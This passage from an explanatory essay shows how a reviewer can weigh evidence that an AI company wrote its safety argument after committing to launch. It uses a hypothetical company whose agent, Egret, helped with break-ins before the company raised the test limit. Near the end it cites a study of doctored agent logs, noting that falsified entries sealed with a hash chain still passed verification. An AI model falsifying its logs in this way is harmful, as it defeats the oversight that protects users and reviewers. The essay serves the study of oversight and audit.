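It is therefore safer to report how strongly the signs favor one explanation and let readers supply their own starting odds. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, includes a verbal scale for this. A ratio between 3 and 10 means that the observations are "slightly more probable" under one account than the other. Below about 3, they don't help to decide between the two. Halden's 6.4 counts as "slightly more probable", which sounds much milder than 86%. The alternative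 figure of 2.4 is near the boundary at 3, where the expert has to use judgement.

Fairfield and Charman reach a similar view by measuring evidence in decibels, so that a ratio of 10 counts as 10 decibels and a ratio of 100 as 20. Halden's three signs come to roughly 3, 9 and −4 decibels, or 8 in total. Fairfield and Charman would call evidence decisive at about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000. They also cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that one decibel is about the smallest difference people can reliably judge, so it isn't worth arguing over whether Halden's figure is 84% or 87%.

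### Signs with a common cause

A suspicious reviewer can always find more signs. For example, Halden's chief executive had at most five days to study the safety argument, and the public saw it only after the launch. If each of these two signs is also twice as probable under the post hoc explanation, the product rises from 6.4 to 25.6 and the probability of that explanation rises to 96%.

But one tight schedule could have caused the late draft, the short review and the late publication. Suppose schedules are tight in 90% of post hoc releases and 45% of the others, and that a tight schedule always causes all three signs while a relaxed one causes none. Each sign has a ratio of 2 on its own, and all three together also have a ratio of 2 because they always appear together. Once the reviewer has counted the late draft, the other two signs add nothing, and the answer stays at 86%. At a real company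 the signs would not always appear together, so the extra ones would add something, though much less than multiplying the ratios suggests.

The same error helped to convict Sally Clark of murder after two of her babies died. A medical expert told the jury that the chance of two natural cot deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million, a figure he got by squaring the chance of one. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the calculation invalid, because unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely. The Society also pointed out that two murders may be even rarer than two cot deaths, so the rarity of one explanation means little until it is compared with the rarity of the other. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003.

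Another problem, according to the letter, was that the expert's figures came from the same data used to choose which features of the family to count. A reviewer makes the same mistake by reading the whole file, noticing something odd and then calling it a sign. Writing the list of signs before opening the file avoids this.

When signs are connected, Fairfield and Charman judge each one given the explanation and all the signs already counted. Halden withdrew the feature two days after raising the limit. A company that had just excused one bad result might look for an easy concession to show that it takes tests seriously. If that motive raises the probability of the withdrawal under the post hoc explanation from 0.2 to 0.35, the ratio becomes 0.7 and the result 92%. Witnesses can be connected too. If two engineers tell the reviewer that the old limit was too strict, but both got the idea from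 the same memo, the second engineer's statement adds very little.

The order in which a reviewer considers the signs should not change the conclusion. A reviewer who reaches a different conclusion by starting with the withdrawn feature has made a mistake, so repeating the assessment in another order is a useful check.

### Innocent explanations

Each suspicious sign has an ordinary explanation that a reviewer can test.

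| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would separate it from rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| The first draft came after partners had access | Late documentation: the team reasoned before day 10 and wrote afterwards | Messages or test summaries from before day 10 that state the conclusion, preferably with a copy outside the team |
| The argument and the product changed in the same week | Parallel work: the team revised each in response to the other | Whether problems in the argument ever changed the product, or only the wording |
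| Halden loosened the limit after a miss | A saturated test, meaning one that nearly every recent model fails whether or not it is dangerous | Older models' scores, complaints about the test from before day 20, and what the person who proposed the new limit had seen |
| A caveat disappeared between sign-off and publication | Legal editing: lawyers removed confidential details | The lawyers' comments, and whether the chief executive signed a version with the caveat |

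A single record can change the result a lot. Suppose the reviewer finds a message from day 12 in which a security engineer complains that Halden's previous model, in use for a year without trouble, also scores above 10%. The change of limit would then be only slightly more probable under the post hoc explanation, and lowering the ratio from 8 to 1.5 would reduce the result from 86% to 55%. If the reviewer instead finds that the launch manager proposed 15% an hour after seeing the score of 14%, and that nobody had complained before, a ratio of 20 might be fair, which would raise the result to 94%. So it makes sense to look for such records before debating whether the ratio should be 8 or 3.

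The reviewer should also ask the people involved, but be careful about what their answers prove. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the fact that someone made a statement as the evidence, rather than the content of the statement. The launch manager would almost certainly say that the old limit was too strict, whether or not that was the real reason, so the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An admission that goes against the speaker's interests is stronger evidence.

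Outsiders most easily miss the possibility that the safety argument and the system were developed in parallel. Barrett and colleagues tested their method on an imaginary robotics company that was deciding whether to let an AI agent write its code. They found that working on the safety justification also changed the system and the decision. For instance, a team that discovers a gap in its argument may restrict the product to less critical uses. A reviewer should therefore hope to find an argument that changes along with the product.

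An argument that fits together perfectly is less reassuring than it looks. Barrett and colleagues warn of "pathological coherence", which authors achieve by leaving out what doesn't fit, and they give post hoc rationalizations as an example. They suggest asking whether anyone has smoothed away expert dissent, whether the case admits doubts in one section and neutralizes them in the summary, and whether it holds together only because its authors drew a narrower boundary around the system. The last question is especially relevant to Egret. If Halden's argument defines "break-ins" so that it leaves out the tasks Egret completed, that is a more serious problem than the argument's late date.

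### Evidence that a test changed something

The withdrawn feature counts in Halden's favor as strongly as a sign with a ratio of 2.5 would count against it. If the reviewer left that feature out, the odds would be 16 to 1 and the probability 94%. Every long record contains a few awkward messages and late documents, so a reviewer who collects only those will reach much the same verdict on every company.

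Finding no withdrawal is also evidence. By the table's figures, a company whose argument informed its decision withdraws something in half of its releases, and a committed company does so in a fifth. The probabilities of no withdrawal are therefore 0.5 and 0.8, a ratio of 1.6 toward post hoc assembly. This ratio holds only if the reviewer has searched thoroughly enough to find any withdrawal that occurred. Looking for features that Halden dropped, delays it accepted and customers it turned away takes as much work as looking for thresholds it moved.

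Favorable signs need the same scrutiny as suspicious ones. The folder feature may already have been late, and the test may have given managers a respectable reason to drop it. The engineers' task list would show whether the feature was finished. Its withdrawal is also much better evidence if partners had already paid for it than if nobody had asked for it, because Halden would have had more to lose.

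### Wording the finding

The 86% figure comes from treating the release as a single decision, but the withdrawn feature has little to do with whether Egret helps criminals. For the claim about break-ins, the relevant signs are the late draft and the loosened limit, so the ratio is 2 × 8 = 16, perhaps somewhat less because the withdrawal suggests that Halden acts on some of its tests. For the claim about deleting files, the withdrawal is much stronger evidence than it is for the release as a whole, since a company that ignored its file tests would rarely drop a feature because of one. If the probability of a withdrawal is 0.05 for such a company and 0.5 for one that heeded its tests, the ratio is 0.1. Multiplying by 2 for the late draft gives 0.2, or 5 to 1 in Halden's favor.

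| Claim in Halden's argument | What the record shows | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Egret gives criminals little help with break-ins | Egret scored 14% on day 20 against a limit of 10%. On day 22 Halden raised the limit to 15%. The reviewer found no earlier discussion of the limit. | These observations are more probable if Halden had already committed itself than if the argument informed the decision |
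| Egret will not delete customers' files by mistake | Halden withdrew the folder feature on day 24, citing a test | These observations are slightly more probable if the argument informed the decision |

The wording follows the Forensic Science Regulator's advice. The findings use "the reviewer found no earlier discussion", which is a fact, instead of "there was no earlier discussion", which is an inference. They avoid "consistent with" because a late draft is consistent with both explanations. They describe how probable the observations are, but not how probable it is that Halden acted post hoc, because that depends on the starting odds and on evidence the reviewer may never see.

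The table uses neutral verbs. The Regulator notes that "pushed" and "shoved" can describe the same act but leave different impressions, and so can "raised the limit" and "weakened its safeguards".

A reviewer who has no data on how often honest companies move thresholds should say that the probabilities come from experience and that other reviewers may estimate them differently. The report should also say whether Halden has given its own account. If it hasn't, the reviewer can write the most plausible innocent account, label it as the reviewer's own, and offer to evaluate Halden's when it provides one.

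Expert witnesses may describe what somebody did, but the court decides whether it was dishonest or reckless. Safety reviewers have an additional reason not to judge individuals, because many people edit a safety argument. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which an analyst files a report and a series of reviewers correct it. The better the reviewers are at catching mistakes, the less the final report reveals about the analyst, since a careless first report ends up as accurate as a careful one. Egret's published argument is therefore poor evidence about any one engineer.

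In the same model, a match between the first and last reports is more informative when review is good, because a mistaken first report would probably not have survived. So Halden should keep first drafts, which may be the only protection for an engineer whose correct warning someone else later edited out. This result holds only if reviewers actually correct mistakes. If the launch manager can overrule everyone, a first draft that survives to publication shows only that the manager approved of it.

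### When staff know what reviewers look for

Companies learn what to avoid from any published list of signs. The accounting scholar Michael Power has studied this problem in auditing for decades. In *The Audit Society* (1999), he argued that audits impose their own values and often harm the organizations they examine. *Modelling the Microfoundations of the Audit Society* (2019) describes how this happens day by day. Organizations rearrange themselves so that auditors can check them, and staff who keep producing the required audit trail come to treat it as a plain record of the facts, even if they know what it leaves out.

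Halden might start opening a file called "Safety argument" on day 0 of every project because reviewers check when the first draft began. Suppose committed companies learn this trick and only 22% of them still draft late, while honest teams see no reason to change and 45% still do. The ratio for a late draft then falls from 2 to about 0.5, so a late draft now counts in a company's favor. Reviewers who keep using the old ratio will mostly catch honest teams that draft late.

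Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses the objection that the theory relied on cases where auditing had visibly taken over, which can't show how often that happens. Power's 2019 paper argues that audit trails can do good, because a value that nobody records may not exist in practice in an organization. A team that fills in "what result would stop this launch?" only to satisfy a reviewer still has to think of an answer.

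Some checks are harder to perform by rote. Barrett and colleagues propose asking the person who approves a system to explain the safety case in their own words, defend it without AI assistance and predict how it would change if one piece of evidence were weaker. Halden's chief executive could open a file on day 0 without reading it, but could hardly answer these questions on day 28 without having read anything. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tested how well these checks work.

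Staff may also stop writing things down, as Judge Kleinfeld predicted in the whaling case. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, provides an unusually clean test of this. Its interest-rate committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and members believed that staff erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts of all the taped meetings existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish these and later transcripts after five years.

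Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared the meetings before and after. Members interrupted one another less and read more from prepared remarks. The least experienced members, who had the most to lose from looking foolish, covered more topics and used more figures in the discussion of the economy, which they could prepare for. In the debate about what to do, they spoke up less often and used less dissenting language. They also had more influence on what other members discussed next, so Hansen and colleagues concluded that better preparation probably mattered at least as much as the lost candor.

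According to LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017), the share of sentences containing words of reasoning rose from 14.3% before the Fed's transcripts were published to 18.6% afterward. The rise began around Greenspan's appointment in August 1987, six years before anyone knew about the transcripts, so simply comparing the two figures would have been misleading.

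For a company, the worrying part is the loss of dissent, because a reviewer hopes to find objections like the junior engineer's on day 22. The Fed's five-year delay in publishing transcripts did not prevent a loss of dissent there.

British evidence on the freedom of information law, which lets anyone request official documents, differs for officials and senior politicians. *Note of mtg between Lord Burns and Prof Hazell* (2015) records the view of Hazell, an academic who had studied the law, that a "chilling effect" could mean less thorough advice, less frank discussion or poorer records. Ministers were convinced that the effect existed, but Hazell had found no strong evidence of it. Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, reports that officials took record-keeping more seriously because they expected more trouble from lacking a record than from having one. Senior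 politicians responded differently. An inquiry in Northern Ireland found that people had kept no minutes of some meetings in order to frustrate requests, and ministers across Britain moved business to private messages that later disappeared.

Companies can do the same. In 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist and expressed surprise at how much it did to keep written records from regulators and litigants. ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback'* reports that he still declined to punish the company for failing to preserve internal chats, since he could decide the case without them.

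The British officials' behavior suggests that a missing record should count against a safety claim more than an embarrassing one does. Before the project starts, a reviewer can tell Halden which records to keep, such as the reason for any change to a limit. If one is missing, the reviewer marks the claim as unsupported, without guessing why it is missing.

### How accurate are these judgments?

No study seems to have measured how accurately reviewers can tell after-the-fact reasons from real ones by reading an organization's records. Courts and inquiries have reached verdicts, but nobody has an independent way to check them. The ratios in this section could therefore be far off, and so could the intuitions of reviewers who use no numbers.

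The closest measurement concerns the logs of AI agents. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 115 records of agents at work and made one careful change to a copy of each, removing something, altering something, or adding something that never happened. Twenty people then read the records, with three readers per record, and the majority verdict counted.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
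|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of people | 37% | 10% | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 2.0 |

A flag from the human panel would count as only "slightly more probable" on the forensic scale. Claude noticed larger changes no more easily than small ones. The AI readers were also overconfident, overstating by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence was independently supported.

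Comparing the main record with a second one worked far better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate log of what passed between each agent and its model, outside the software that wrote the main record. Checking the record against this log caught 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. When they made the software write false entries and seal them with a hash chain, the seal passed verification every time.

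In the experiment, a doctored log disagrees with what happened, so a second log can expose it. But a post hoc argument in a safety review may contain no false statements, and an outside copy of it would match perfectly. The reviewer therefore needs an independent record of the decision, such as the contract or a partner's note of what Halden promised on day 10.

Reviewers' accuracy could be measured. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends testing experts on cases where the organizers know the right answer and the experts don't, if possible without telling the experts that it is a test. Halden could set up twenty practice releases. Half the teams would learn on the first day that the release will go ahead whatever they find, and the other half would have real power to stop it. Each team would write a safety argument and keep its normal records, and outside reviewers would use these files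 to judge which teams had that power. The results would replace guesses like 0.4 and 0.05 with measured rates, at least for practice releases, where no one's bonus depends on the launch.
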